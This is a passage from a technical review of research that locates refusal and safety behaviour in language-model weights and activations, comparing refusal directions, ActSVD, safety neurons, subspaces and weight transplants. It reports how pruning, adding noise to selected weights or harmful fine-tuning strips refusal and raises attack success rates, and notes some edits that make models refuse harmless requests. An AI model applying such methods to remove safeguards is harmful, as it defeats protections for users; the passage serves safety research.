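Variation in the safety data causes the opposite problem. If a third coordinate represents the topic of the request, safety outputs might lie at (10, 1, 5) and (10, 1, −5), and utility outputs at (10, −1, 0). The topics cancel in the average, so difference-in-means still points along the second coordinate. ActSVD does not average, so if it keeps two safety directions, one of them lies along the topic coordinate. After separation, each safety output extends 5 units along the topic coordinate and only about 2 along the direction that distinguishes safety from utility.

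The two methods also use different activations. Wei and colleagues apply ActSVD to seven matrices in each layer, but only two of them write to the residual stream, where Arditi and colleagues look for refusal. The outputs of the other five lie outside the residual stream. ActSVD also uses tokens from the response, while Arditi and colleagues use the formatting tokens before it.

*Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) found a similar effect of shared activity in three real models. For 200 harmful requests, Nakamura subtracted the base model's activations from the chat model's and took the singular value decomposition of the differences. A shift common to harmful and harmless prompts dominated the top direction, so its average cosine with the difference-in-means refusal direction was only 0.18 to 0.39. Subtracting the average shift on 200 harmless prompts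 raised the cosine to 0.50 in Qwen-2.5-7B, 0.77 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.86 in Gemma-2-9B.

Part of this rise follows from the calculation itself. After the subtraction, the average remaining shift equals the chat model's difference-in-means vector minus the base model's. If the base model's vector is small, this shift must be close to the refusal direction.

Nakamura also found that a direction's rank in the decomposition is a poor predictor of its importance. In Llama, removing the top direction lowered the refusal rate from 97% to 84%, but the rate was 99% when the second was removed. The decomposition ranks directions by how much activity lies along them, which may not match how much later layers use them. The same caution applies to ActSVD.

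### How one training step changes refusal

The outer product also shows how training on one set of prompts can change refusal on another. A plain gradient step with learning rate η changes W by −η Σ δxᵀ, where the sum runs over the training tokens. For a new input x′, the layer's output changes by −η Σ δ(x·x′). If the layer writes to the residual stream and r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, the output's coordinate along r changes by

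−η Σ (r·δ)(x·x′).

The factor r·δ measures how the training loss changes with movement along r. It is positive if that movement makes the training answer less likely, as expected when the answer is helpful and r promotes refusal. The factor x·x′ measures how much the new input overlaps with the training input. The table shows the effect of one training token with η = 0.1.

| r·δ | x·x′ | Change along r |
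|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 4 | +0.2 |

In the first row, refusal weakens because the training answer pushes against it and the new input overlaps with the training input. In the second row, the push is the same, but refusal doesn't change because the two inputs are perpendicular. In the third row, the inputs overlap, but refusal doesn't change because a small movement along r doesn't affect how likely the training answer is. The last row shows what training on refusals should do.

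Overlap can be large even when two prompts have little in common. If a harmless training prompt gives the layer the input (10, −1) and a harmful request gives it (10, 1), the dot product of the two inputs is 99, while that of the training input with itself is 101. The step therefore changes the refusal coordinate 98% as much for the harmful request as for the training prompt. A large shared component, perhaps from formatting or grammar, could thus cause training on harmless data to affect how the model handles harmful requests. This fits the argument by Wang, Hu and colleagues that the topic of fine-tuning data matters less than whether the data pushes the model to answer.

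*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) applies the same algebra to a whole training run. A trained layer's output for a new input is its output before training plus a sum of all past error signals, each multiplied by the overlap between the new input and the training input that produced that error signal. An input perpendicular to every training input therefore gets the same output as before training. Such inputs are probably rare in language models. *AGZO* (2026) finds that the inputs to a layer in GPT-2 concentrate in relatively few directions, which makes overlap more likely.

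The formula describes one layer and assumes that x′ stays fixed. In a full model, earlier layers also change during training, which alters x′, and later layers may respond differently to the same refusal coordinate. Most developers use the Adam optimizer, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so the update is no longer a sum of outer products. LoRA changes the formula's second factor, the overlap between x and x′. B starts at zero, so the first step changes only B, and the overlap becomes (Ax)·(Ax′). Training on one input then affects the output for another only through the few directions that A preserves.

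### What each description leaves out

Training changes an MLP layer in two ways, which Katz and colleagues call "imprint and shift". A gradient step adds copies of the training inputs to the first matrix or subtracts them from it, which changes what activates each neuron. It also changes the second matrix so that the neurons' output moves toward the training answer.

A refusal direction r describes only what the model writes to its activations. The direction would be the same whether a component of 3 along r came from one neuron that writes 3 or from three neurons that each write 1, and whether those neurons responded to violent language, to a particular phrase or to every prompt.

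Researchers have to compare each neuron's output weights with a direction in activation space to find out which neurons write along it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) does this in QwQ-32B for neurons linked to the model's remarks that it is being tested. These neurons write partly along the refusal directions of their layers. Their average cosine with those directions is close to zero because some write toward refusal and others against it. The comparison does not show which prompts activate the neurons.

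A list of safety-critical weights does not show what those weights jointly add to the activations. Two sets with no weights in common could produce the same component along r, which might explain why Orgad and colleagues found two sets of refusal weights in Llama that barely overlapped.

Different weights can produce the same behavior, since rotating the residual stream and its matrices together leaves the model's answers unchanged. For example, a neuron with input weights (1, 0) has only one nonzero weight, but after a 45-degree rotation its input weights are (0.71, 0.71), so it depends equally on both. The refusal direction also rotates but remains a single direction, and the rank of every matrix stays the same.

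*SliceGPT* (2024) uses this freedom to compress models. According to *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), the rotation is exact when each layer normalizes its input by length alone and any separate scaling factors have been merged into the matrices. It can fail when a model normalizes a layer's output before adding it to the stream. Llama 2 uses the first design, so its number of safety-critical weights depends partly on the coordinates that training produced. Those coordinates may not be arbitrary, because Adam treats each weight separately and could favor some axes.

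*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) makes a related argument from small models trained with different random seeds. It proposes that the models' activations match after a rotation but their weights do not, because each attention or MLP component can produce the same outputs with different weights.

Changing a matrix by ΔW changes its output by ΔWx, which varies with the input x, whereas adding a fixed direction to the activations has the same immediate effect on every prompt. *Why Steering Works* (2026) treats the added direction as a change to the layer's bias, which does not depend on x. Projecting a direction out of the activations makes a change that does depend on x, so it corresponds to a change in the matrix.

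Activation edits that vary with the input can come much closer to fine-tuning. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* that, to first order, a small shift in an MLP's input has effects of the same form as small changes to the matrices applied to it. Changing the output matrix adds a term that this shift does not produce, but a shift after the MLP can produce it. When they trained input-dependent shifts after each whole layer, accuracy came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning on average. They tested ordinary tasks, so the result does not show that such shifts would reproduce the effects of safety training.

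### Why the sparsity figures are not comparable

Wei and colleagues attribute safety to about 3% of the weights. Arditi and colleagues attribute refusal to one direction in activation space, which in a 7-billion-weight Llama model is one of 4,096 dimensions, or 0.024%. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of the weights and the second is a share of the dimensions. Two simple changes to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix show why this matters.

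| Change to the matrix | Share of weights changed | Share of ranks in the change |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to each weight on the diagonal | 0.024% | 100% |
| Add 1 to every weight | 100% | 0.024% |

Adding a nonzero constant to each diagonal entry of a square weight matrix is a full-rank change, even though it affects few of the weights. Adding the same constant to every weight is only a rank-1 change, because the resulting change in output always lies along one direction. Projecting a refusal direction, given by the unit vector r, out of the output of a matrix W is similar to this second case. It subtracts rrᵀW, which has rank 1 but usually changes every weight.

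Changing 2.5% of ranks is not comparable with changing 3% of weights. The first is a change of rank 100 or less. Specifying a rank-100 change to a matrix of this size takes about 809,000 numbers, or 4.8% of the matrix's 16.8 million, but the change can alter every weight. Both percentages also reflect limits that Wei and colleagues placed on the edits they compared. Edits of that size were enough to weaken refusal, but this does not measure how much of the model is involved in refusal.

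Counting directions also has problems. In Nakamura's three models, 12 to 17 directions accounted for 95% of the squared size of the activation changes on harmful prompts. After the average change was subtracted, 76 to 80 directions were needed to account for 95% of what remained. Unrelated contrasts, such as English versus French text, needed only about two to three times as many directions as the 12 to 17 for safety. A small number of directions is therefore common for simple concepts and not specific to safety.

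### From low-rank activations to a low-rank Fisher matrix

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connects low rank in activations to low rank in weight space. Its theory of how fine-tuning erodes safety relies on the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the model's output probabilities change when its weights move in each direction. If the matrix has low rank, only a small share of the possible directions of weight change affects those probabilities, at least for small changes.

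For a square layer with d inputs and d outputs, they flatten each example's gradient, δxᵀ, into a vector g with d² entries. Averaging ggᵀ over the safety examples gives the empirical Fisher matrix, which has d² rows and d² columns. They make two assumptions:

- The layer's outputs on the safety data span only k dimensions, with k much smaller than d.
- The error signals δ lie in the same k-dimensional subspace.

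If δ always lies in a k-dimensional subspace, the average gradient has rank at most k and the empirical Fisher matrix has rank at most k × d. The Fisher bound holds because k numbers are enough to specify δ and d numbers are enough to specify x, so every product δxᵀ lies in a space of at most k × d dimensions. With d = 4,096 and k = 10, this bound is 40,960 out of a possible 16.8 million, or 0.24%.

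The proof uses only the assumption about error signals. If W is invertible, the assumption about outputs gives the same bound on its own, because the inputs must then also span only k dimensions. With both assumptions, the bound falls to k², or 100 in this example. Both assumptions require the vectors to lie exactly in a small subspace, but real activations usually have small components in many other directions, so the result holds approximately at best.

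Springer and colleagues also estimated the Fisher matrix from 100 safe answers, after compressing the gradients with a random projection, and found that its eigenvalues fell sharply, which suggests that a few weight directions dominate. However, this measurement cannot test the theorem's bound, because an estimate from 100 gradients has rank at most 100, and even for k = 1 the theorem allows a rank of d, which is in the thousands for most language models. The theorem also applies to any dataset that meets its assumptions, so a low-rank Fisher matrix would not show that the structure is specific to safety.

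## Whether the located weights are repeatable and specific to safety

A search that ranks weights will produce a list of top-scoring weights on any data. If the list identifies a part of the model that handles safety, a search with different harmful requests should return much the same weights, and those weights should matter little for anything else. Li and colleagues tested whether the lists repeat across datasets. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether the directions in which safety training changed the weights are specific to safety, in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*.

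### Four methods on ten datasets

Li and colleagues call any part of a model a "safety region" if modifying it changes the model's safety behavior. They compared four ways of finding such regions. The SNIP and Wanda scores, which they count as one method, select individual weights.

SafeNeuron selects whole rows or columns of weight matrices. It measures how much the model's activations on a harmful request change when a row or column is missing, and keeps the rows and columns that have a large effect on every request in the dataset. NLSR, which works on LoRA fine-tuning, trains a LoRA update that makes a model safer, exaggerates that update, reduces its rank, and selects the largest entries of its matrices A and B.

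SafeLayer selects a run of consecutive layers. It finds the layers where activations on harmful and harmless requests begin to diverge, then sets the boundaries of the run by scaling the weights of candidate layers and counting how many harmless requests the model refuses.

For each of the first three methods, Li and colleagues took the dataset from the original work and sampled nine more from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of harmful questions. They ran the search on all ten and computed the intersection over union (IoU):

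IoU = (number of units in all ten sets) / (number of units in at least one set)

For two sets, the IoU is the Jaccard index. They then removed every unit that the same method selected on Alpaca and computed the IoU again. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, with ranges covering cutoffs from the top 1% to the top 9% of weights.

| Method | Unit | IoU | IoU without utility units |
|---|---|---|---|
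| SNIP | Single weight | 0.29–0.42 | 0.17–0.24 |
| Wanda | Single weight | 0.57–0.72 | 0.27–0.35 |
| SafeNeuron | Row or column | 0.62 | 0.16 |

These methods gave similar figures in the other models. NLSR was less consistent, with an IoU of 0.45 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.39 in Llama-3-8B and 0.01 in Mistral-7B. Without utility units, these values fell to 0.09, 0.08 and 0.001, respectively.

Li and colleagues replicated SafeLayer only in part. Activations on harmful and harmless requests diverged in the same middle layers on all ten datasets, but the exact boundaries of those layers did not replicate. The original code for counting refusals was unavailable, so they used GPT-4 as a judge, which agreed closely with a human rater. They could not reproduce the published number of refusals for Llama 2. The upper boundary also varied across three datasets of harmless requests that sound harmful. In Llama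 2, which has 32 layers, the candidates for that boundary included layers 16, 20, 24 and 29.

Li and colleagues conclude that current methods do not identify a stable region that is independent of the dataset. They add that such a region may not exist.

### Comparing the overlap with chance

An IoU of 0.29 sounds low, but its meaning depends on what unrelated sets would give. Suppose each search picked a fraction q of the weights at random. A given weight would be in all ten sets with probability q¹⁰ and in at least one with probability 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰, so the expected IoU is approximately

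q¹⁰ / (1 − (1 − q)¹⁰).

If ten sets each contained a fraction q of the weights, chosen independently at random, their expected intersection over union (IoU) would be about 10⁻¹⁹ for q = 1% and 6 × 10⁻¹¹ for q = 9%. At q = 9%, fewer than one of the roughly 6.5 billion weights that SNIP ranks in Llama-2-7B-Chat would be expected to appear in all ten sets. The observed IoU of 0.42 at that cutoff implies that more than 250 million do.

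The other methods also exceed chance by a wide margin. SafeNeuron keeps fewer than half of the rows or columns in any matrix of this model, and ten random sets containing half of them would have an IoU of about 0.001. Even NLSR's IoU of 0.01 in Mistral is far above the 10⁻⁷ expected from random sets of the same size.

The ten-way IoU is also a strict measure, because a weight missing from just one of the ten sets is excluded from the numerator. If ten sets of 100 weights have 80 weights in common and the other 20 in each set appear in no other set, the union has 80 + 200 = 280 members. The IoU is then 80/280, or 0.29, although any two sets share 80% of their weights. With an IoU of 0.29, the weights common to all ten sets could make up anywhere from about 31% of each set, if every other weight appears in nine sets, to 80%, if every other weight appears in only one.

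So the lists repeat, but imperfectly. Some of the disagreement is probably sampling noise, since each SNIP or Wanda search used only 128 examples, and some comes from the choice of datasets. When Li and colleagues added datasets one at a time to a SafeNeuron search in Llama-3-8B, the ninth PKU-SafeRLHF sample lowered the IoU without utility units by only 3.3%. When they reversed the order and added the original dataset last, the IoU fell by 23.7%. An overlap that seems stable may therefore reflect only that the datasets come from the same source.

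Li and colleagues also built datasets that each contained one kind of harm. SNIP and Wanda tended to select more similar weights for datasets on more similar topics, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. These correlations come from five categories, which form ten pairs, and the one for SNIP in Llama-2-7B-Chat was not statistically significant. For SafeNeuron, which they tested on 12 categories, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28.

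### Overlap from weights that matter for everything

Weights can be repeatably located without being specific to safety. For example, a weight that helps the model write grammatical English would score highly on all ten datasets and raise the IoU.

Wanda is especially prone to this. Its score depends directly on the size of each weight, which is the same for every dataset, so two searches on unrelated topics would select many of the same weights. This probably explains why Wanda's IoU is so much higher than SNIP's.

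Removing the utility weights tests this explanation. If these weights were spread evenly over the union, removing them would not change the IoU. Suppose instead that, in the example with 280 weights, 40 of the 80 common weights also matter for utility and none of the other 200 do. The IoU then falls from 0.29 (80/280) to 0.17 (40/240).

With both cutoffs at 1%, removing the utility weights from the real sets reduced their IoU in Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0.29 to 0.20 for SNIP and from 0.57 to 0.31 for Wanda. Weights that every safety dataset selects are therefore more likely to serve utility as well than weights that only some of the datasets select.

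The remaining overlap is still far above chance, but it may not be specific to safety either. Alpaca contains few discussions of crime or weapons, so weights that help the model discuss such topics could remain after the subtraction. Weights just below the utility cutoff could remain too. A useful control would be to select weights on ten datasets for some other narrow ability, such as arithmetic, and subtract the Alpaca weights in the same way. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether an IoU of 0.2 is unusually low or typical of this procedure for any ability.

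### Different weights with the same function

IoU measures how much two sets of weights overlap, not whether they have the same effect. Sets that barely overlap can have the same effect, as Orgad and colleagues' two sets of refusal weights in Llama did. Weights that they chose using one category of harm also affected other categories. Li and colleagues did not test whether the regions from their ten datasets were interchangeable, but they suggest that other parts of a model might compensate for a region that someone freezes or removes.

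In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, a separate group, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), looked for such compensation in ten vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They use "neuron" to mean a single coordinate of a component's output. They replaced each candidate neuron's activation on harmful requests with its average on safe ones and measured how much less likely the model became to begin with a refusal. They kept the candidates whose effect clearly exceeded that of 300 control neurons, then held them at those averages and repeated the search.

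In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, three rounds of searching with text requests found 76, 22 and 7 neurons. Across the ten models, the first round found 38% to 78% of the total. Li, Zhang and colleagues interpret the neurons found later as backups that become important once the main neurons are silent. Some may instead have narrowly missed the first round's cutoff, but that seems less likely for Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking, where the second round found more neurons (55) than the first (50).

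Even three rounds of searching did not find everything that contributes to refusal. On openly harmful requests, silencing all the neurons found lowered the refusal rate by 87 percentage points in Qwen3-VL-2B but by only 8 in Qwen3.5-9B. In some models, silencing them mainly removed stock refusal phrases without changing whether the model refused.

If other neurons can take over refusal, training might lead them to do so. *NeuronGuard* (2026) proposes training the model with the neurons that dominate refusal suppressed, so that more of the model learns to support refusal. The method periodically searches for the dominant neurons again because the earlier list goes out of date as the weights change.

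### The same neurons with different functions

Conversely, one set of neurons can contribute to several behaviors. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B supervised fine-tuning, then preference training for harmlessness. They ranked MLP neurons by how much the preference training changed their activations and kept the top 20,000, or about 3% to 6% of the total.

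They then ran the model from before preference training but set these neurons to their activations in the safer model. This recovered over 90% of the improvement in safety, while doing the same with random neurons had no effect. The benefit carried over to other sets of harmful prompts. When they repeated the training with five random seeds, the selected neurons overlapped by more than 95%.

Chen and colleagues found much better agreement than Li and colleagues did, but they tested something different. They varied the randomness in training, whereas Li and colleagues kept the model fixed and varied the data used for the search. Chen and colleagues also used a training method that left the original weights alone and only rescaled activations, which makes it easier for the same neurons to emerge each time.

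The selection of neurons was repeatable, but the neurons were not specific to safety. When Chen and colleagues trained models for helpfulness instead, about 15,000 of the neurons selected were the same as those selected for safety, whereas two random sets of 20,000 neurons in Llama 2 would share about 1,100. Replacing the shared neurons' activations in the safety-trained Llama 2 with those from the helpfulness-trained one made it more helpful but less safe. The reverse replacement made the helpfulness-trained model safer but less helpful.

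Safety training and helpfulness training seem to use many of the same neurons but activate them differently. A list of neurons wouldn't show this difference. Subtracting the helpfulness neurons from the safety neurons would be worse, because it would discard neurons that affect safety.

### Projecting useful and harmful updates

Ponkshe and colleagues avoided lists of weights and looked at directions instead. They started from the change that alignment, a company's whole post-training process, made to each weight matrix:

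Δ = W(aligned) − W(base)

They used the singular value decomposition of Δ to find its top k output directions and the projection P onto the subspace these directions span. Several proposed defenses assume that such a subspace contains a model's safety training, and that protecting it during later fine-tuning would therefore preserve safety.

They tested aligned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5. They fine-tuned each model on 20,000 school maths problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful question-answer pairs. T is the resulting change to a weight matrix, and PT is the part of T inside the alignment subspace. They added only PT to the aligned model, then measured GSM8K accuracy for the maths update and AdvBench harmfulness, scored from 1 to 5, for the harmful update.

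Neither update was concentrated in the subspace. The share of T's squared size that the subspace captured rose in proportion to the number of directions, as it would for a random subspace. However, the top alignment directions affected behavior more than other directions did. The table compares keeping the top half of the directions with keeping a random half.

| Model | Accuracy: before | Full update | Top half | Random half | Harm: before | Full update | Top half | Random half |
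|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 2.80 | 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.37 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 1.74 | 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 1.55 | 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.78 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 1.47 | 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 1.30 | 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.53 |

In every model, the top half increased both accuracy and harm more than the random half did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions make any kind of learning more effective and are not specific to safety.

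The effect may not be as even as they suggest. In Llama-2-7B, the top half's advantage in harm was 0.52, or 31% of the full update's effect, while its advantage in accuracy was 0.01, or 10%. The advantage was proportionally larger for harm in all five models except Qwen2.5-7B. These comparisons are rough, because a change of 0.01 in accuracy is 4% to 14% of the full effect. The results are consistent with some directions mattering somewhat more for safety than for maths, but not with any mattering only for safety.

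The results are strong evidence that harmful fine-tuning doesn't act mostly through a small subspace. Keeping only the part of the update in the top 1% of directions, about 40 per matrix in Llama-2-7B, raised the harm score from 1.74 to just 1.81, while the full update raised it to 3.41.

### Filtering a contaminated dataset

Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether a company that offers fine-tuning could remove the harmful part of an update and keep the useful part. They trained each model on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the update inside the alignment subspace. Harmfulness fell as they removed more directions, but so did accuracy. Removing the top alignment directions reduced accuracy more than removing random ones did, and it did not reduce harmfulness any faster.

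The Llama-2-7B results suggest that the size of the update mattered more than which directions were chosen. The full update raised accuracy from 0.20 to 0.30 and the harm score from 1.74 to 3.08. With half the directions left, accuracy was 0.25 or 0.26 and the harm score was between 2.09 and 2.15, whether the researchers used alignment directions or random ones. The model kept at least half of the gain in accuracy but less than a third of the increase in harm. Without a random control, merely shrinking an update can therefore look like selective filtering. Qwen2.5-7B showed no such consistent benefit.

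The researchers checked several other explanations. MMLU scores stayed stable in the two Qwen models they examined, and those models refused only 3% to 6% of harmless requests that sound harmful. Restricting the projection to one layer at a time did not separate safety from learning in any of the ten layers tested. A Llama model they trained for safety with DPO showed the same pattern.

### Comparing the subspaces of different updates

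The alignment subspace might be the wrong place to look, so Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the leading directions of several updates with one another. They used the same overlap ratio, from 0 to 1, that Wei and colleagues used for ActSVD. For random subspaces, the expected overlap is the larger number of directions divided by the dimension of the space, or about 0.10 for subspaces of 100 and 400 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space.

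Alignment and harmful fine-tuning change safety in opposite ways, but the overlap ratio ignores sign because it squares each cosine. Their overlap should therefore be high if both updates acted mainly through a shared safety subspace. All pairs of updates overlapped more than chance, but alignment and harmful fine-tuning were not the pair with the largest overlap in any layer of any model. The maths and harmful updates typically overlapped most.

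That result could simply reflect how the updates were produced. The maths and harmful updates both started from the aligned model and came from the same short training procedure, while the alignment update came from a company's much longer one. Ponkshe and colleagues partly addressed this by doing their own fine-tuning of base models on safe answers. The resulting safety update overlapped more with the maths update than with the harmful one.

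But this training did not make the models very safe. The harm score of Llama-2-7B fell only from 4.27 to 3.54, compared with 1.74 for Meta's aligned version. Because the training taught the models so little refusal, the resulting weight changes may not reliably show where refusal is located.

### Comparing activations

In the last experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues applied the overlap ratio to activations. They ran 5,000 maths prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through each model and found the leading directions of each set's activations. The directions for harmful and maths prompts overlapped more than random subspaces would. The two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the maths prompts, as they would have if harmful content had a distinct subspace. Replacing the maths prompts with harmless prompts from a dataset about refusal gave similar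 results.

One of the harmful sets came from ToxiGen, which contains toxic and non-toxic statements about groups of people rather than requests that a model would normally refuse. The two harmful sets may therefore have had less in common than their labels suggest.

The overlap ratio can also be high even when two sets are perfectly separable. In the earlier example, with outputs of (10, 1) on safety data and (10, −1) on utility data, the leading directions have an overlap of (99/101)², or 0.96, but difference-in-means separates the sets completely.

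### Which claims conflict

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that no linear subspace, in weights or activations, isolates safety. They accept that refusal directions can control one fixed model on a particular kind of prompt, but argue that this does not establish a subspace that remains specific to safety as the model changes. Their results are compatible with those of Arditi and colleagues, because a mean difference can control refusal even if it accounts for little of the total activity and also affects other behavior.

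The evidence is stronger for leading directions than for all possible subspaces. Suppose alignment changes a matrix by 10 units along a direction for following instructions and by 1 unit along a perpendicular direction for refusal. The leading direction accounts for 100/101 of the squared change but includes none of the change for refusal. Including more directions would eventually capture refusal, but it would also capture much else.

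Deleting a sparse set of weights can be a full-rank change, so pruning could selectively remove safety behavior even if no small subspace is specific to safety. How selective pruning is remains uncertain. When *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) applied Wei and colleagues' procedure to Llama3-8B, the attack success rate reached 88%, but accuracy on ordinary tasks dropped by 13%.

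The ActSVD results are harder to reconcile with the broadest version of Ponkshe and colleagues' claim. ActSVD removes a subspace of each matrix's outputs, and in Llama-2-7B this weakened refusal without lowering accuracy on multiple-choice tests, though the method was less selective in the 13B model. ActSVD derives its directions from the model's outputs on refusals, whereas the alignment update includes everything the company taught the model.

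*Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports another result that seems to conflict with Ponkshe and colleagues' findings. The gradient from safety examples lies mostly in a few directions, which are nearly opposite to the gradients from harmful examples. After harmful fine-tuning raised a Llama 3 8B model's attack success rate to 95.5%, further training on a single refusal brought it back to 0% and barely changed scores on ordinary tasks. But a gradient describes the next small step from one set of weights, while the updates that Ponkshe and colleagues compared are the sum of many steps. Safety and harmful gradients could oppose each other at every step and still share most of their directions with useful training.

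Repeating the projection experiment with ActSVD's directions instead of the alignment update's could test the remaining disagreement. If harmful fine-tuning depended on ActSVD's directions much more than maths training did, they would be specific to safety in the way a defense requires. If both kinds of training depended on them equally, the finished model would need these directions for refusal, but later training would also use them for other things.

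## Whether weight and activation methods point to the same structure

Even one method applied to one model selects partly different weights when the dataset changes, so a weight search and an activation search are unlikely to agree perfectly. Agreement could mean that both methods select the same depth and type of component, such as MLPs in the middle layers, or the same individual parts, such as particular neurons. It could also mean that changing what one method found affects the model in the same way as changing what the other found.

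Two methods can agree in one respect but not in another. They could both select neurons in layer 12 without selecting any of the same ones. Two sets with no neurons in common could still have the same effect on refusal, and Chen and colleagues found that the same neurons can support different behaviors.

### Depth and component type

Copying weights from a safety-trained model into a less safe counterpart tests whether those weights are sufficient for refusal. For this test, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, paired a 7-billion-weight Qwen model with a version given extra safety training, and Llama-3.1-8B with a version fine-tuned on safety data. They kept only harmful prompts that the safer model refused and its counterpart answered, up to 30 per test, and inspected all the answers by hand. The table shows how many of the 30 prompts the less safe model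 refused after receiving the copied weights.

| Pair | Test | Attention weights copied | MLP weights copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | TwinPrompt | 5 | 19 |
| Qwen | SGXSTest | 2 | 17 |
| Qwen | AdvBench | 10 | 27 |
| Llama | TwinPrompt | 5 | 21 |
| Llama | SGXSTest | 0 | 4 |
| Llama | AdvBench | 0 | 17 |

MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as attention weights in every test. In a larger test on the Qwen pair, MLP weights restored 61 of 100 refusals, while attention weights restored 8. The MLP weights also made the model refuse 33 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 2 for the attention weights.

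Part of this difference may come from size, since the MLPs contain about seven times as many weights as attention in the Qwen pair and about four times as many in the Llama pair. The ratio of 61 to 8 is close to what we would expect if refusals rose in proportion to the number of weights copied. The experiment shows that MLPs carry most of the refusal that a transplant can transfer, but it does not show that a typical MLP weight matters more than a typical attention weight.

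To compare depths, Zong and colleagues copied the MLPs four layers at a time. They first chose the block that restored the most refusals, then kept adding whichever remaining block helped most. Layers 8–11 came first in all six searches, one for each pair and test, but they won outright in only four, each time by a single prompt. In the other two, both on SGXSTest, they tied with other blocks, and the researchers broke the tie by counting safe answers that were not refusals. With 100 prompts on the Qwen pair, layers 8–11 still came first, restoring 13 refusals, while layers 20–23 restored 11.

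Copying larger parts of the network gives less consistent results. In the Qwen pair, copying all the weights in the second half of the layers restored 44 of 100 refusals, while copying the first half restored only 24, even though it includes layers 8–11. In the Llama pair, copying the first half restored 18 of 30 refusals on TwinPrompt, and copying the second half restored none. No single block of MLPs in the Llama pair restored more than two refusals, so its refusal seems to depend on many layers together.

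The blocks' effects were also not additive. In five of the six searches, adding another block sometimes reduced refusals. In the Llama pair on SGXSTest, refusals fell from eight to four when the researchers added a seventh block. A block's importance therefore depends on which other blocks are present, so testing each one alone cannot fully map refusal.

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, measured how sensitive a finished model's safety is to each weight. Their score, Expected Safety Impact, is

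|σ(w) × ∂S/∂w|.

S is the average probability that a judge model considers the answers to harmful prompts safe, and σ(w) estimates how much the weight w typically varies. SNIP multiplies the gradient by the weight itself instead of by σ(w). Choosing one token at a time blocks the gradient from the judge back to the weights, so the researchers replaced each chosen token with a weighted mixture of tokens.

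To test the score, they added random noise to the highest-scoring 1% of weights in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The attack success rate on a separate set of harmful requests rose from 15.3% to 59.1%. Noise in the same number of weights chosen by SNIP raised it to 37.6%, and noise in random weights to 15.6%. Only full compliance counted as success, so incoherent text should not have inflated the result. However, the test did not measure utility, so the selected weights might also matter for other abilities.

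In ordinary (dense) models, the highest scores were in the middle layers, especially in attention's value matrices, which determine what information each token passes on. Many were also in MLPs. But in mixture-of-experts models, which replace an MLP with several alternatives, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them, the highest scores were in the experts of the late layers.

The importance of value matrices is compatible with the weak effect of copying attention weights. A matrix can be essential to refusal even if safety training barely changed it, and copying such a matrix into a less safe model would do little. Zhou and colleagues' results on attention heads in Llama 2 fit this explanation.

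In *Tripwire*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) searched activations instead. They defined a neuron as one row of either input matrix in an MLP, and recorded neuron activations at the last token of 200 harmful prompts, 200 harmless prompts and 200 general knowledge questions. They kept neurons that were significantly more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, using a correction meant to limit false positives to about 5% of the neurons selected.

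They then removed neurons that also responded strongly to ordinary tasks, using the ratio

ρ = (knowledge average − harmless average) / (harmful average − harmless average).

For example, a neuron that averages 1 on harmless prompts, 4 on harmful ones and 1.6 on knowledge questions has a ratio of 0.2. The researchers discarded neurons with a ratio above 0.5 and ranked the rest by how reliably their activations separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. The statistical guarantee covers only this difference in activations. To test whether the neurons cause refusal, they held 2,500 neurons at their average activations on harmful prompts. In Llama 2 this lowered the average attack success rate on adversarial prompts from 43.0% to 0.8%, but the model also refused 15% of ordinary requests.

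| Study | Models | Component type | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zong and colleagues | Qwen pair (28 layers) and Llama pair (32 layers) | Mainly MLPs | Layers 8–11, by small margins |
| Qi, Wu and colleagues | Dense models | Attention value matrices and MLPs | Middle layers |
| Qi, Wu and colleagues | Mixture-of-experts models | MLPs | Late layers |
| Zhao, Li and colleagues | Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Searched only MLPs | Peak in layers 12–16 |
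| Zhao, Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | Searched only MLPs | Mostly layers 15–21 |

For dense models, the studies agree only roughly. They all point to layers after the first few, but the layers that stand out in the transplants are earlier than those where neuron activations peak. Both results could be correct if weights in layers 8–11 produce a signal that neurons in later layers respond to. A weight search could then find the source of the signal, while an activation search could find where it is strongest.

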